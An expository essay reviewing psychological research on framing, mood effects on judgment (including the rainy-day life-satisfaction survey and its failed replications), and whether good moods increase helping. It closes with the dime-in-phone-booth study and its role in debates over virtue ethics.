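Demaree-Cotton estimated that wording leaves about 80% of moral intuitions unchanged. If the other 20% reverse with the wording, one of each pair of opposing answers must be wrong, so wording would guarantee error in only about 10% of judgments. That would hardly show that intuitions are unreliable in general.

But her figure came from comparing separate groups, so 20% is only a minimum for s. McDonald and colleagues calculated an average effect for moral judgments of d = 0.50, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points, for example 61% approving under one wording and 39% under the other. At least 22% of people must switch to produce that gap, so at least 11% of judgments are wrong. With their corrected estimate of 0.22, the gap is about 10 points and the minimum error is 5%.

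These percentages don't usefully limit how many judgments could be wrong, because they would be the same if everyone switched answers when the frame changed. Half of all judgments would then be wrong, the same share as expected from random guessing.

The true figure is presumably nearer the minimum, but may be well above it. In Tversky and Kahneman's lottery problems, the totals shifted by 30 points, and 1.7 times as many people changed their answer as that shift required. If moral judgments followed the same ratio, a 22-point gap would mean that about 37% of people switch and at least 19% of judgments are wrong. This is only an illustration, since lotteries are not moral dilemmas and some people in the lottery problems would have changed their answer even if the question had stayed the same. Many moral experiments also use rating scales, on which someone can move from strong to mild approval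 without changing her verdict.

So neither side can settle the matter with group averages. The two positions are also closer than they look. A medical test that is wrong one time in ten is still worth taking, but a sensible patient would repeat it before having surgery. The evidence doesn't justify discarding intuitions, but Sinnott-Armstrong asks only for something like the repeat test, which is reasonable even if Demaree-Cotton's figure is correct.

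### Seeing both versions

One easy way to check an intuition is to consider the case in both wordings. But people who see both versions, as they did with the lotteries, don't always notice that the two are equivalent.

Pointing out the conflict doesn't always resolve it either. In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky reported that people confronted with their conflicting answers to the disease problem were typically puzzled. After rereading both versions, they still wanted to play safe when the outcomes were described as lives saved and to gamble when they were described as lives lost, but they also wanted their answers to agree. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to a visual illusion, which persists even after the viewer knows it is one. They didn't report how many people revised an answer and how many stood by both.

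These reactions make it harder to defend the usual answers to the disease problem. If people thought the two wordings gave them different information or different reasons, they could have said so and kept both answers. Instead, they accepted that the answers should match, so by their own standards at least one was a mistake. However, some of them may only have wanted to look consistent in front of a psychologist, and their discomfort did not help them decide which answer to change.

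## Does a passing mood change how people judge unrelated things?

Mood experiments change how people feel when they answer a question but keep the wording the same, unlike framing experiments. In 1978, Alice Isen and colleagues gave some shoppers in a mall a small free gift. Another researcher, who seemed to be running a separate consumer survey, then asked about the cars and television sets they owned. Shoppers who had received the gift described these products more favorably than those who hadn't, even though the gift had no effect on the products.

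Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Some think a mood changes which memories come to mind, and others think people treat the feeling itself as evidence. The most famous experiment in this dispute was a telephone survey on sunny and rainy days. Researchers have since looked for its main result in samples more than a thousand times larger and found almost no effect.

### Sad moods and sad memories

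In 1981, the psychologist Gordon Bower proposed that emotions are part of the same network of associations as memories. When one item in the network becomes active, the activity spreads to the items connected to it. Sadness is connected to events that once made a person sad, so she recalls those events more easily while she is sad. If someone then asks how her life is going, she thinks of a failed exam sooner than a good holiday, and her answer is gloomier than it would be if she were in a better mood.

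Bower used hypnosis to put people in a happy or sad mood and had them read a story about two men, one cheerful and one miserable. Sad readers later remembered more about the miserable man, and happy readers tended to remember more about the cheerful one. Bower had also reported that people recall a list of words better if they are in the same mood as when they learned it, but in 1985 he and Mayer reported that they could not reproduce this.

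In a 1983 study, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people a short newspaper-style report of one person's death, then asked them to estimate how many people die from various causes. Those who had read the report gave higher estimates than those who hadn't. Estimates rose about as much for unrelated causes as for causes like the one in the report. Johnson and Tversky had expected a death from leukaemia, for example, to raise estimates for other cancers more than for fires. A sad story in which nobody died also raised estimates, and a happy story lowered them.

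If the report had worked by reminding people of similar deaths, their estimates of similar risks should have risen most. Bower's theory can still explain the result, because it links a low mood to bad events of every kind. But we would also expect this result if people retrieved no memories and judged how dangerous the world is by how they felt.

### Blaming the room

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore preferred the second explanation. In their mood-as-information theory, people facing a broad question implicitly ask themselves how they feel about it. They take whatever they feel at that moment as a reaction to the question, so a good mood with an unrelated cause makes their answer more favourable.

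The two theories predict different results when someone learns that her sad mood has an irrelevant cause. If the mood affects her judgment by bringing back sad memories, she will still have those memories. If she has been using the mood as evidence, she should stop.

Schwarz and Clore published two tests of this in 1983, in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In the first, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then rated how happy and satisfied they were with their lives. The experimenters needed a false but believable explanation for the resulting mood. Twenty years later, in *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore recalled that they had considered placebo pills and a story about ions in the air before they chose a small, dark, soundproofed room that an earlier researcher had used for hearing experiments on monkeys.

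The experimenters told some students that earlier participants had complained of feeling "depressed" and "kind of tense" in the room. They told others that the room had made people feel elated, and told a control group nothing about its effects. The students believed the session was about memory for piano notes and that the questions about their lives were there to fill a 25-minute wait.

Students rated their lives lower after describing a sad event, but not if they could blame the room for how they felt. This is hard to explain with the memory theory. The students who could blame the room had also just spent much of the session going over a sad memory, so if recall alone lowered the ratings, theirs should have dropped too.

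The second experiment used the weather. An interviewer pretending to call from out of town phoned 84 people, using numbers from the University of Illinois student directory. She made some calls on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell, and others several days into a new period of rain. She began some calls without mentioning the weather. In others she asked about it in passing, or explained that the study was about how weather affects mood.

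When the interviewer did not mention the weather, people rated their satisfaction with life at an average of 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days, on a scale from 1 to 10, according to figures quoted by Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016) in *Subjective wellbeing*. When she did mention it, people gave higher ratings on rainy days and the gap disappeared. Mentioning the weather should not have raised the ratings if people had lowered them because they thought the rain had made their lives a little worse. They might reasonably have thought so after a week of rain, since she asked about life as a whole "these days".

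In both experiments, suggesting another cause for people's moods removed the effect of bad moods but did not change the effect of good ones. To explain this, Schwarz and Clore proposed in their 1983 article that people look for the causes of unpleasant feelings more than of pleasant ones. They later wrote that this first interpretation of how moods direct people's attention had been "off the mark".

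The weather effect was also very large. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) calculated from the published test statistics that the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.69, so the 1.71-point gap is about one standard deviation (d ≈ 1.0). He compares it with the gap of about 1.5 points, on the same scale, in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed.

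The 84 people were divided among six combinations of weather and question, with about 14 in each. With groups that small, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.3 points, so the data are consistent with a true difference between about 0.4 and 3 points. The interviewers thought it obvious that people are happier on sunny days, and did not notice that mentioning the weather mattered.

### When should a mood matter most?

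Joseph Forgas tried to combine the two explanations in his affect infusion model, set out in full in 1995. "Affect infusion" means that a feeling becomes part of a judgment. In the model, whether this happens depends on how a person reaches the judgment.

| How the person answers | Example | Expected effect of mood |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves a stored opinion | Naming her favourite food | Little |
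| Looks for an answer that serves a goal | Defending a friend | Little |
| Takes a shortcut | Answering a casual survey | Substantial, with the mood serving as information |
| Works the answer out from many details | Judging an unusual stranger | Substantial, through the memories the mood brings up |

According to this model, thinking harder can make a mood more influential, because a person who searches her memory for longer gives the mood more chances to affect what she finds. In support of this, Forgas reported that mood affected people's judgments of couples more when the partners differed in attractiveness than when they were well matched. However, the model is hard to refute unless researchers establish beforehand which kind of thinking a task calls for, because otherwise they can attribute any missing mood effect to a stored opinion.

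A mood can also push a judgment the opposite way. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who sat in a pleasant room rated their lives as a whole more highly than people who sat in an unpleasant one, but were less satisfied with their own housing, presumably because the nice room made their dormitories look worse. In another study they cite, people enjoyed funny film clips more after a film that put them in a bad mood than after one that put them in a good mood.

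Leonard Martin and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a good mood doesn't always count in favor of the thing someone is judging. If a person feels happy after hearing a story that is meant to be sad, and is asked how well the story worked, she will say that it failed. Schwarz and Clore reply that she still takes her happiness as a sign that the story was enjoyable but is judging the story by a different standard, much as someone could find a cookie sweet and still rate it poorly as a salty snack. This defends the theory, but it also means that nobody can predict the direction of a mood effect without knowing what standard people are using.

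### Fear and anger

In 2000 and 2001, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that "bad mood" is too broad a category to explain how people judge risk. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but frightened people tend to see events as uncertain and beyond their control, while angry people tend to feel sure of what happened and who is to blame. Lerner and Keltner therefore expected fear to make the future look more dangerous and anger to make it look safer.

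Lerner and Keltner found that fearful people were pessimistic about what would happen to them, while angry people were about as optimistic as happy people. In the disease problem, people with fearful temperaments leaned towards the sure program and people with angry temperaments leaned towards the gamble. Temperament is not a passing feeling, so they also made people afraid or angry in the laboratory and again found opposite effects on optimism.

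After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner and other colleagues ran a larger test with 973 Americans. People they had prompted to feel afraid estimated higher risks than people they had prompted to feel angry. Many of the questions were about terrorism, though, and fear or anger about an attack is related to the risk of another one.

The evidence is broader for fear than for anger. In 2020, Wake, Wormwood and Satpute combined 68 samples in *The influence of fear on risk taking* and found that fear went with higher estimates of risk and less risk-taking, with an average correlation of 0.22 (a d of about 0.45). A passing emotion can't explain all of this correlation, because they included studies of people who were anxious by temperament or had anxiety disorders, and these people may differ from others in many ways that affect how they see risk.

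If Lerner and Keltner are right, an experiment that compares "negative" with "positive" moods could find no effect on risk judgments because half its unhappy participants were frightened and the other half were angry. Johnson and Tversky's results also become harder to interpret, because a report of a sudden death may frighten readers as well as sadden them, and fear alone would raise their estimates.

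Schwarz and Clore accept that specific emotions carry more information than a general mood. But like Västfjäll and colleagues, they expect emotions to affect unrelated judgments less than moods do.

### Looking for the weather effect again

The 1983 telephone survey is easy to repeat on a large scale, because many national surveys ask about life satisfaction and record the date and place of each interview. Feddersen and colleagues used an Australian survey that interviewed the same people about once a year from 2001, and matched 96,472 answers to records from nearby weather stations. This let them compare the same person's answers on bright and dull days. Comparing different people could mislead, because cheerful, active people may be out when the sun shines and miss the interviewer's call, leaving a gloomier group to answer on sunny days.

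They found that sunshine had a statistically significant but very small effect. A day with one standard deviation more sunlight than average raised satisfaction by 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. By their estimate, satisfaction would differ by about 0.07 points between the dullest and brightest days in the records, or one twenty-fifth of the gap in the 1983 survey. Rain and temperature had no significant effect. Lower air pressure, which usually comes with cloud and rain, was associated with slightly higher satisfaction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine weather cheers people up.

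Feddersen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that weather matters, and argue that ordinary changes in it have an effect that "dwarfs even very large changes in income". Their own estimates don't support that comparison. Doubling a household's income went with a rise of 0.024 × ln 2, or about 0.017 points, slightly more than the effect of one standard deviation of sunlight.

They also tested an idea close to Forgas's, that a passing mood should affect people's reported satisfaction with life as a whole more than their satisfaction with their job or home, because a whole life is harder to evaluate. Weather had almost no significant effect on answers to the survey's nine narrower questions. Its effect on reported life satisfaction also shrank as people took part in more rounds of the survey and got used to answering. Both findings fit the idea, but an effect this small is easy to miss, so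 the results for the narrower questions are not good evidence that weather has no effect there.

Lucas and Lawless analyzed interviews with about a million Americans from all 50 states, conducted over five years. Most weather conditions had no detectable relationship with life satisfaction, and the few that did had very small ones. Unseasonable days, and days unlike the ones just before, made no more difference than other days. Lucas and Lawless checked this because the sunny days in the 1983 study had followed weeks of cloud.

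Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad found more in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, which reports a statistically significant effect in two major Canadian health surveys. The effect was stronger among women and people in poor health. Other studies differ on the direction of the effect. Feddersen and colleagues cite one American study in which warmer days lowered life satisfaction and another in which they raised it, up to a point. None of the large surveys they cite found an effect close to as large as the original.

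Heat may be an exception for feelings themselves. *How weather conditions affect well-being* describes an analysis of Gallup data from more than 1.8 million people, who reported less joy and more anger and tiredness when the temperature was above 21°C. But they were reporting how they felt, so this doesn't show that heat distorts judgment.

### Was it ever about the weather?

Schwarz raised a different objection to these comparisons in an email that Simonsohn describes. He pointed out that the 1983 experiment tested whether people misattribute their moods, and used weather only to produce a mood. The large surveys do not measure mood. If sunshine barely affected the mood of the people in them, the surveys provide little evidence about what happens to people whose mood does change.

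Weather seems to be a poor way to change a mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, concludes from earlier research that temperature, rain and humidity hardly affect how people feel, however strongly people believe they do. He adds that a project of his own went unpublished.

Simonsohn argues that this defence creates a problem for the original result. In the 1983 theory, weather changes mood, and mood then changes the answer. If weather hardly changes mood, it can't change the answer by 1.7 points. A defender would have to say that the weather on those few days in Illinois affected students' moods far more than weather normally does.

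Simonsohn also considers the possibility that the first sunny day of spring may well be unusually cheering. This did not produce the gap, which arose because people interviewed on rainy days were unusually dissatisfied. Those days came well into a rainy spell, so they should have been much like most other rainy days.

Another difference is that the Australians had answered many questions before the one about their lives, so they might already have connected their mood with something else. Simonsohn replies that the students in Illinois had been awake for hours before the telephone call and had presumably judged a lecture or a conversation in that time. He admits this isn't conclusive, because a mood might regain its influence as the day goes on.

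He also rejects the idea that a national sample is too varied to show the effect. The Australians' answers varied less than the students' (standard deviations of 1.52 and 1.69), and comparing each person only with themselves removed much of the remaining variation.

The surveys remove one of the two original pieces of evidence for mood as information, but they don't show that it is false, and Simonsohn does not conclude that it is. The reason to think people had mistaken a rainy-day mood for dissatisfaction with life was that mentioning the weather closed the gap between sunny and rainy days. If there was no real gap, its apparent closing was probably chance too. The other original piece of evidence, the experiment with 61 students in a soundproofed room, remains.

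### Nine more tests

In 2017, Yap and colleagues addressed Schwarz's objection by going back to experiments that tried to change people's mood and then asked about their lives. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes their reasons and results. Yap's team collected as many of these studies as they could find, including one that questioned football fans after their team had won or drawn an important match. The studies averaged 11 people per group and typically reported an effect size (d) between 1 and 2.5.

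Effects that large are suspicious even before anyone repeats the studies. If a sad memory or a drawn match affects life satisfaction only by changing a person's mood, then:

d (life satisfaction) = d (mood) × r (mood and life satisfaction)

Here r is the correlation between mood and life satisfaction among people in the same group. It can't be more than 1, so the effect on life satisfaction has to be smaller than the effect on mood unless the two are perfectly correlated. The average induction in the meta-analysis by Joseph and colleagues shifted mood by d = 1.32. For an induction of that strength to change life satisfaction by d = 2, the correlation would have to be about 1.5, which is impossible. Some inductions are stronger than average, and imperfect mood scales understate changes in mood, but these can hardly explain a whole literature of such results.

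Yap and colleagues ran nine replications, some close copies of earlier experiments and others looser versions, with 118 to 401 people in each and 2,046 in total. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction. Lucas reports that the pooled effect was about d = 0.15, less than a tenth of the average in the original studies.

Mostly non-significant results are what we should expect if the true effect is 0.15, because an experiment that divides 200 people into two groups has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect that small. If all nine studies measured the same effect, their combined estimate has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so the true effect is probably above zero. An effect of 0.15 would amount to about a quarter of a point out of ten on the Australian scale.

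This makes the rest of the theory very difficult to test. Researchers would need about 5,600 people in four groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting whether blaming a mood on an irrelevant cause removes an effect of 0.15. The experiment in the soundproofed room had 61 people. So we don't know whether mood as information or Bower's network better explains the small effect that remains.

Lucas cites other evidence that mood has little influence on how people rate their life satisfaction. Eid and Diener measured people's mood and life satisfaction repeatedly over three months. Mood varied a lot, but life satisfaction stayed fairly steady, and its temporary changes were only weakly related to changes in mood.

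Answers about life satisfaction do fluctuate for other reasons. When Lucas and two colleagues asked the same people the same question at both ends of a one-hour interview, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.62, although the questions in between seemed to make little difference. In a large Gallup survey, Angus Deaton found that people rated their lives moderately lower when asked about politics first. Adding one question that returned their attention to their own lives removed the effect. Mentioning the weather had a similar effect in 1983, but nobody has shown that the political questions acted through mood. They may simply have given people something discouraging to think about.

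The small estimates should be treated with caution, partly because laboratory moods are mild. Diener, Cha and Oishi (2023) point out in *Reinterpreting mood induction experiments* that people's mood hardly changes in absolute terms in many experiments, even when the effect size is large. For example, if ratings on a nine-point mood scale have a standard deviation of 0.75, a drop from 7 to 6 is a d of 1.33, but a person at 6 is still in quite a good mood. Diener and colleagues found that this is typical, with participants in the "negative" groups often still reporting slightly more good feeling than bad. We therefore can't learn much from these experiments about someone who is truly miserable.

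### Judgments other than life satisfaction

In Forgas's model, a passing mood should not change how people judge their own lives or other familiar subjects, because they have thought about them many times and probably have an opinion ready. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* reports an experiment in which researchers successfully put people in good or bad moods and asked them about their working conditions, health and personality. The moods had little or no effect on the answers, and a second experiment gave the same result.

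A few items showed hints of an effect, such as having "too much to do" at work, job satisfaction, and support from colleagues. The researchers ran so many statistical tests that some of these hints would probably have appeared by chance. They also caution that the general result may apply only to neutrally worded questions.

Mood may matter more when people have little other information. In *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness*, about 120 people had to decide whether ambiguous cues signalled a reward or a punishment. Compared with a neutral mood, an induced sad mood made the cues seem less pleasant, and people who found them less pleasant were more likely to expect punishment. This fits the mood-as-information account well, since people seem to have treated an unpleasant feeling as evidence about the cue. But the researchers did not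 manipulate pleasantness separately from mood, so the link between unpleasantness and expecting punishment is only a correlation.

People also can't look up the answer when they predict the future. In *Explicit and Implicit Affect and Judgment in Schizotypy*, people who felt better at the time of the study thought good events were more likely to happen to them. The correlation was 0.21 in the comparison group, so differences in feeling accounted for about 4% of the variation in those predictions. It was 0.42 among people who take little pleasure in company and 0.49 among people with unusual perceptions and magical beliefs. However, the study did not manipulate mood, and the correlation may arise because people whose lives are going well have good reason to be cheerful and to expect good things.

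Mood probably does affect people's judgments, but much less than the early experiments suggested, at least for mild moods and familiar questions. Rain, for example, is unlikely to lower a person's opinion of her life by nearly two points out of ten. For judgments of risk, which emotion a person feels seems to matter more than whether it is pleasant, though the evidence is better for fear than for anger.

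## Does a good mood make people more helpful?

Helping a stranger takes more effort than telling a researcher that life is going well. In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin published two experiments in which a small piece of luck seemed to make people far more helpful. Psychologists still cite the second, in which callers found a coin in a phone booth, as evidence about mood, and philosophers have used it to argue that people lack stable characters.

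### Cookies in the library and a dime in the phone booth

In the first experiment, someone gave cookies to some of the students working in a library. A different person then asked students to volunteer as assistants in an experiment, telling some that they would help the participants and others that they would distract them. Students who had received cookies were more willing than the others to help but less willing to distract, so the cookies had not simply made them more likely to agree to any request.

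However, a student who receives a cookie has also just seen somebody being kind, and may copy the kindness without feeling any happier. The second experiment, which Croom (2014) describes in *Vindicating virtue*, avoided this problem by using a coin that nobody seemed to have given. The experimenter either left a dime in the coin return of a pay phone in a shopping mall or left the slot empty. A woman pretending to look in a shop window watched the caller's reflection in the glass. When the caller left, she walked slightly ahead and dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. The experimenter didn't tell her which callers had a dime waiting, so that she would drop the papers the same way for everyone.

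The callers were 24 women and 17 men in San Francisco and Philadelphia.

| | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Dime in the slot | 14 (88%) | 2 |
| No dime | 1 (4%) | 24 |

The sample is small, but chance is a poor explanation of the result. If the dime made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in the dime's favour would occur about once in 20 million experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 55 to 93 percentage points, so even its lower end is above the 50-point gap in the original disease problem.

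That calculation assumes that the two groups differed only in whether they found a dime, and with so few people, a small flaw in the procedure could matter a lot. For example, the woman was watching the callers, so she might have seen some of them pocket a coin.

The effect is also suspiciously large. The conversion used for the disease problem gives a d of about 2.8. If the dime worked only by improving people's mood, it should have changed their mood by at least that much, which is more than twice what the average laboratory induction achieves. A dime in 1972 was worth less than a dollar today, so it seems unlikely to have had twice the effect of a film. Nobody measured the callers' moods, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it did.

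Only 4% of the callers who found nothing helped, which is also strangely low. In a 1975 experiment by Mathews and Canon, which involved no coins, 80% of passers-by helped a man who had dropped some books when there was no unusual noise nearby. The man seemed to be injured, which presumably made people more willing to help, but the difference is very large.

### Trying the coin again

*The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), by other researchers, calls a lack of helpfulness one of the major problems of the time and says the coin finding would have important social implications "if replicated".

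Early attempts to replicate the phone booth finding had mixed results. Blevins, whose master's thesis was titled *Feeling Good and Helping: Really?* (1974), repeated the experiment with Murphy and found that the coin made no significant difference. Levin and Isen then tested another kind of help in *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* (1975). They left a stamped letter in the phone booth, as if someone had forgotten it, and callers who found a dime were more likely to mail it. Weyant and Clark tried this version in *Dimes and Helping* (1976) and found that people who got a dime mailed the letter no more often than people who didn't.

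The letter has an advantage over the dropped papers because no assistant is present to influence the caller. The help is also less immediate, since the caller can ignore the letter without a stranger noticing and has to remember to mail it later. A good mood might therefore affect one kind of help and not the other, but this can't explain why Levin and Isen found an effect on letters and Weyant and Clark did not.

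*Feeling Good and Helping: How Quickly Does the Smile of Dame Fortune Fade?* reports two further studies in which people received a reward and then someone with no apparent connection to the giver asked them for help. The researchers, who also prevented participants from copying one another, found no relationship between the reward and helping, whether they recorded only who helped or also distinguished three degrees of help.

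Small samples can't explain these failed replications if the true effect is as large as the one first reported. If the true rates of helping were 88% for finders and 4% for other callers, an experiment with ten people in each group would get a statistically significant result about 98% of the time. The replications could still have missed a modest effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, an experiment would need about 100 people in each group.

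Textbooks have been slow to reflect these findings. Lumen Learning, for example, still teaches that finding a coin in a phone booth is enough to put people in a good mood and make them helpful.

Other pleasant events have produced large effects. An article in Merion West describes a 1997 study in which Robert Baron had a stranger ask shoppers in a mall for change. Near clothing stores, 22% of men and 17% of women helped. Near shops that smelled of cookies or cinnamon rolls, 45% of men and 61% of women did. But the shoppers chose their own routes, and those near the food shops may have been in less of a hurry than those near the clothing stores. The person asking for change could presumably smell the food as well, which may have affected how they asked.

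### Does a happy person want to help, or want to stay happy?

Isen thought that a good mood brings pleasant thoughts to mind, much as sadness brings sad memories to mind in Bower's network theory. A happy person asked for help then thinks of what is good about helping and about the person asking. Alternatively, she may treat her good mood as information about the request.

According to the mood-maintenance explanation, happy people help because helping is pleasant and prolongs their good mood. If so, they should refuse more often than other people when a task would spoil that mood.

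We can't tell from the cookie experiment which explanation is right, because distracting a stranger is both unkind and unpleasant. A better test needs a task that is kind to the person asking but unpleasant for the helper. In 1978, Isen and Simmonds again left dimes in phone booths, then asked callers to read and evaluate some statements. When callers expected the statements to put them in a bad mood, those who had found a dime were less willing to help than those who hadn't. This favours mood maintenance, although other researchers had failed to reproduce the earlier finding that people who find a dime are more helpful.

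But a 1984 experiment by Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini suggests that happy people have reasons to help other than protecting their mood. The researchers gave people a harmless pill and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. Happy people who believed this had no need to protect their mood, but they still helped more than people in a neutral mood. In *Mood, Self-Awareness, and Willingness to Help*, Berkowitz (1987) reports the researchers' conclusion that mood maintenance plays a relatively unimportant part in helping by people who feel good. The two results are compatible if the wish to stay happy explains why happy people turn down unpleasant tasks but not why they accept pleasant ones.

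Berkowitz thought that what happy people think about themselves matters as well. In his first experiment, 108 women read 50 statements that grew more cheerful, grew gloomier or stayed neutral. Some then sat facing a mirror or wrote about themselves, both of which direct attention inward. Finally, the experimenter asked each woman, as a favour, to add up columns of numbers for as long as she liked.

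Women who had read the cheerful statements did significantly more work than the others, and turning their attention to themselves increased the effect. In a second experiment, the number of good and bad thoughts the women had about themselves predicted how much work they did, while their ratings of their mood did not. This suggests that the thoughts a mood brings up may matter more than the feeling itself, but the finding is only a correlation.

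The first experiment also shows how easily research of this kind can go wrong. After inspecting the data, Berkowitz left out all 36 participants tested by a fourth experimenter, because she didn't seem to have changed their moods. He thought she had been so friendly to everyone that the statements made little difference. He may well have been right, but he still dropped a quarter of the participants after seeing some of their results.

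Carlson, Charlin and Miller (1988) used a meta-analysis to compare the explanations. They collected 61 experimental conditions that let them compare people in a good mood with people in a neutral one. Judges read each experiment's procedure and rated features relevant to six hypotheses, such as how pleasant the requested task was. The researchers then checked which features were associated with larger effects, holding the others statistically constant.

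Carlson and colleagues found support for four hypotheses. The first is mood maintenance. The second is that good moods increase helping most when people's attention is on their own good fortune rather than someone else's. The third is that pleasant events increase helping by giving people a better opinion of others. The fourth is that good and bad moods affect helping through separate processes, with happy people responding especially to the rewards of helping. The researchers also found partial support for an explanation based on self-awareness and for the idea that helping is a by-product of the pleasant thoughts that come with a good mood.

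A test that supports or partly supports all six hypotheses does little to show which are right. They don't exclude one another, so all could be partly true. But studies with pleasant tasks may also have differed from studies with unpleasant ones in ways that nobody rated, and publication bias could have produced part of the pattern.

### Why sad people sometimes help

Berkowitz describes some experiments in which sad people helped less than people in a neutral mood and others in which they helped more. In his own first experiment, 8 of the 14 women who refused to do any work had read the gloomy statements. But the women who read those statements didn't report feeling significantly worse than the neutral group, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of sadness.

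Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed the negative-state-relief account in 1973. They argued that people learn that helping feels good, so a sad person may help to cheer herself up. On this account, she would help mainly when helping is easy and she believes her mood can improve. In the pill experiment, which was designed to test the second condition, sad people helped more than others only if they thought their mood could still change. Berkowitz adds that strong distress may instead make people hostile or eager to get away.

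The pooled evidence also suggests that sadness slightly increases helping. *The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior* (Fan and Cheng, 2026) combined 41 studies with 10,173 participants and found an average correlation of 0.13 between sadness and helpful behaviour, equivalent to a d of about 0.26. The size of the effect varied with people's stage of life but not significantly with how researchers had made them sad.

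Fan and Cheng used p-curve, a method that examines how far the p-values of significant results fall below the usual threshold, and concluded that publication bias was not responsible. Their conclusion is too strong, because p-curve can show that some published effects are real but not that their published sizes are right. Researchers haven't agreed on the wider pattern for emotions either. Another meta-analysis, *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), cites inconsistent results across studies as the reason for a new analysis.

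If both happy and sad people help slightly more than people in a neutral mood, helping doesn't follow the pattern of mood-congruent judgment. Sadness could make a person think worse of the world, and she could still hold a door open because helping makes her feel better.

### Following people through the day

When experimenters give people gifts to improve their mood, any extra helping could be due to the gift, the giver or the mood. Diary studies avoid this problem by recording moods that arise in daily life. Pronizius, Forbes and colleagues (2024), in *Everyday helping is associated with enhanced mood but greater stress*, questioned 803 people five times a day for a week during the COVID-19 lockdowns of spring 2020, and 303 of them again that winter. Each time, participants rated their mood from 0 to 100 and reported whether they had helped anyone since the previous entry.

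The researchers preregistered a prediction that changes in mood would be related to later helping, but they found no significant relationship in either round. The first round was precise enough to rule out a large one. If the published coefficients are changes in log odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, a mood 15 points better than usual raised the odds of helping by at most about 12%. The second round was smaller and could not rule out an increase of up to about 50%.

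The relationship did appear in the other direction. People rated their mood about 2 points higher after helping someone than when they hadn't helped, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier mood. So if a survey finds that cheerful people are more helpful, it may be because helping made them cheerful.

Isen and her colleagues could reasonably object that this was a poor test of their idea. In their 1976 experiment, the effect of a small gift on helping faded within about 20 minutes, whereas hours could pass between two diary entries. The kind of help also differed. When Pronizius and colleagues asked participants in the second round for an example, most had helped friends or family, and only about 2% had helped a charity. People may shop for a parent in lockdown whatever their mood, while their willingness to help a stranger pick up papers may depend much more on it.

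Pronizius and colleagues cite several other diary studies that found a link between good moods and later helping, and one by Taquet and colleagues that found none in more than 28,000 people. A good mood may still make people a little more willing, for a few minutes, to do a small, pleasant favour. If so, the effect is far smaller than the one in the phone booth study.

### What philosophers made of the dime

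In the late 1990s, the philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman used the coin study and other experiments to challenge virtue ethics, the approach to ethics, going back to Aristotle, that centres on a person's character. Virtue ethicists usually see a virtue as a robust trait, so that a compassionate person can be relied on to act compassionately in many situations, even when tempted not to. If finding a dime determines whether someone helps, compassion seems to have little to do with it. Harman concluded that there is "no empirical basis for the existence of character traits".

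An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* entry sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If robust traits typically govern behaviour, careful observation will show that people behave consistently across situations.
2. Careful observation does not show this.
3. So robust traits do not typically govern behaviour.

The coin study supports the second step less directly than it seems to, because Isen and Levin observed each caller only once. As in a framing experiment with two separate groups, the result can't show whether the same people are always more helpful than others. Finding a coin could make everyone more helpful without changing who is most helpful.

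The study was so useful to Doris and Harman because it left almost no room for such differences. Only 3 of the 41 callers behaved differently from the majority of their group. The other experiments in the debate had less extreme results. In Darley and Batson's 1973 study of seminary students who passed a man slumped in an alley, 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Croom points out that some students helped and others didn't in every condition, so the situation can't be the whole explanation. This reply hardly works against the coin study as published, but it would if the results had been more typical.

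A single act is also a poor measure of anyone's character. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May gave 10,865 schoolchildren tests of honesty, self-control and helpfulness, and the results of any two tests correlated at only about 0.20. Critics of virtue ethics cite this figure as evidence against robust traits. But Croom notes that the correlations rose to between 0.50 and 0.60 when researchers combined five tests. This is roughly what we should expect if each test measures a real tendency along with a lot of noise. By the standard formula for the reliability of k combined tests with an average correlation of r:

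reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 5 × 0.20 / (1 + 4 × 0.20) ≈ 0.56

One test of a child's honesty is a poor guide to how the child will do on the next, but five tests together give a fair idea of how honest that child tends to be. Whether someone picks up papers once in a mall is no better a guide to how helpful they tend to be than a single test is to a child's honesty.

#### How much do the failed replications matter?

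Doris and other sceptics about character don't think their case depends on any single study. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry still lists the phone booth study first among its examples. In response to worries about replication, it says that philosophers should look for trends across many findings. It also says that situations affect behaviour to a surprising degree, that a wide range of research supports this main observation, and that few participants in the debate dispute it.

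This is a fair defence of the claim that situations matter, but a weaker one of the claim that trivial things matter as much as the dime seemed to. Being late is at least some reason to hurry past a stranger, and in Milgram's obedience experiments, an authority told people to continue giving what they thought were electric shocks. Finding a dime gives nobody a reason to help or to refuse. Combining many studies doesn't solve the problem if publication bias inflated all their results.

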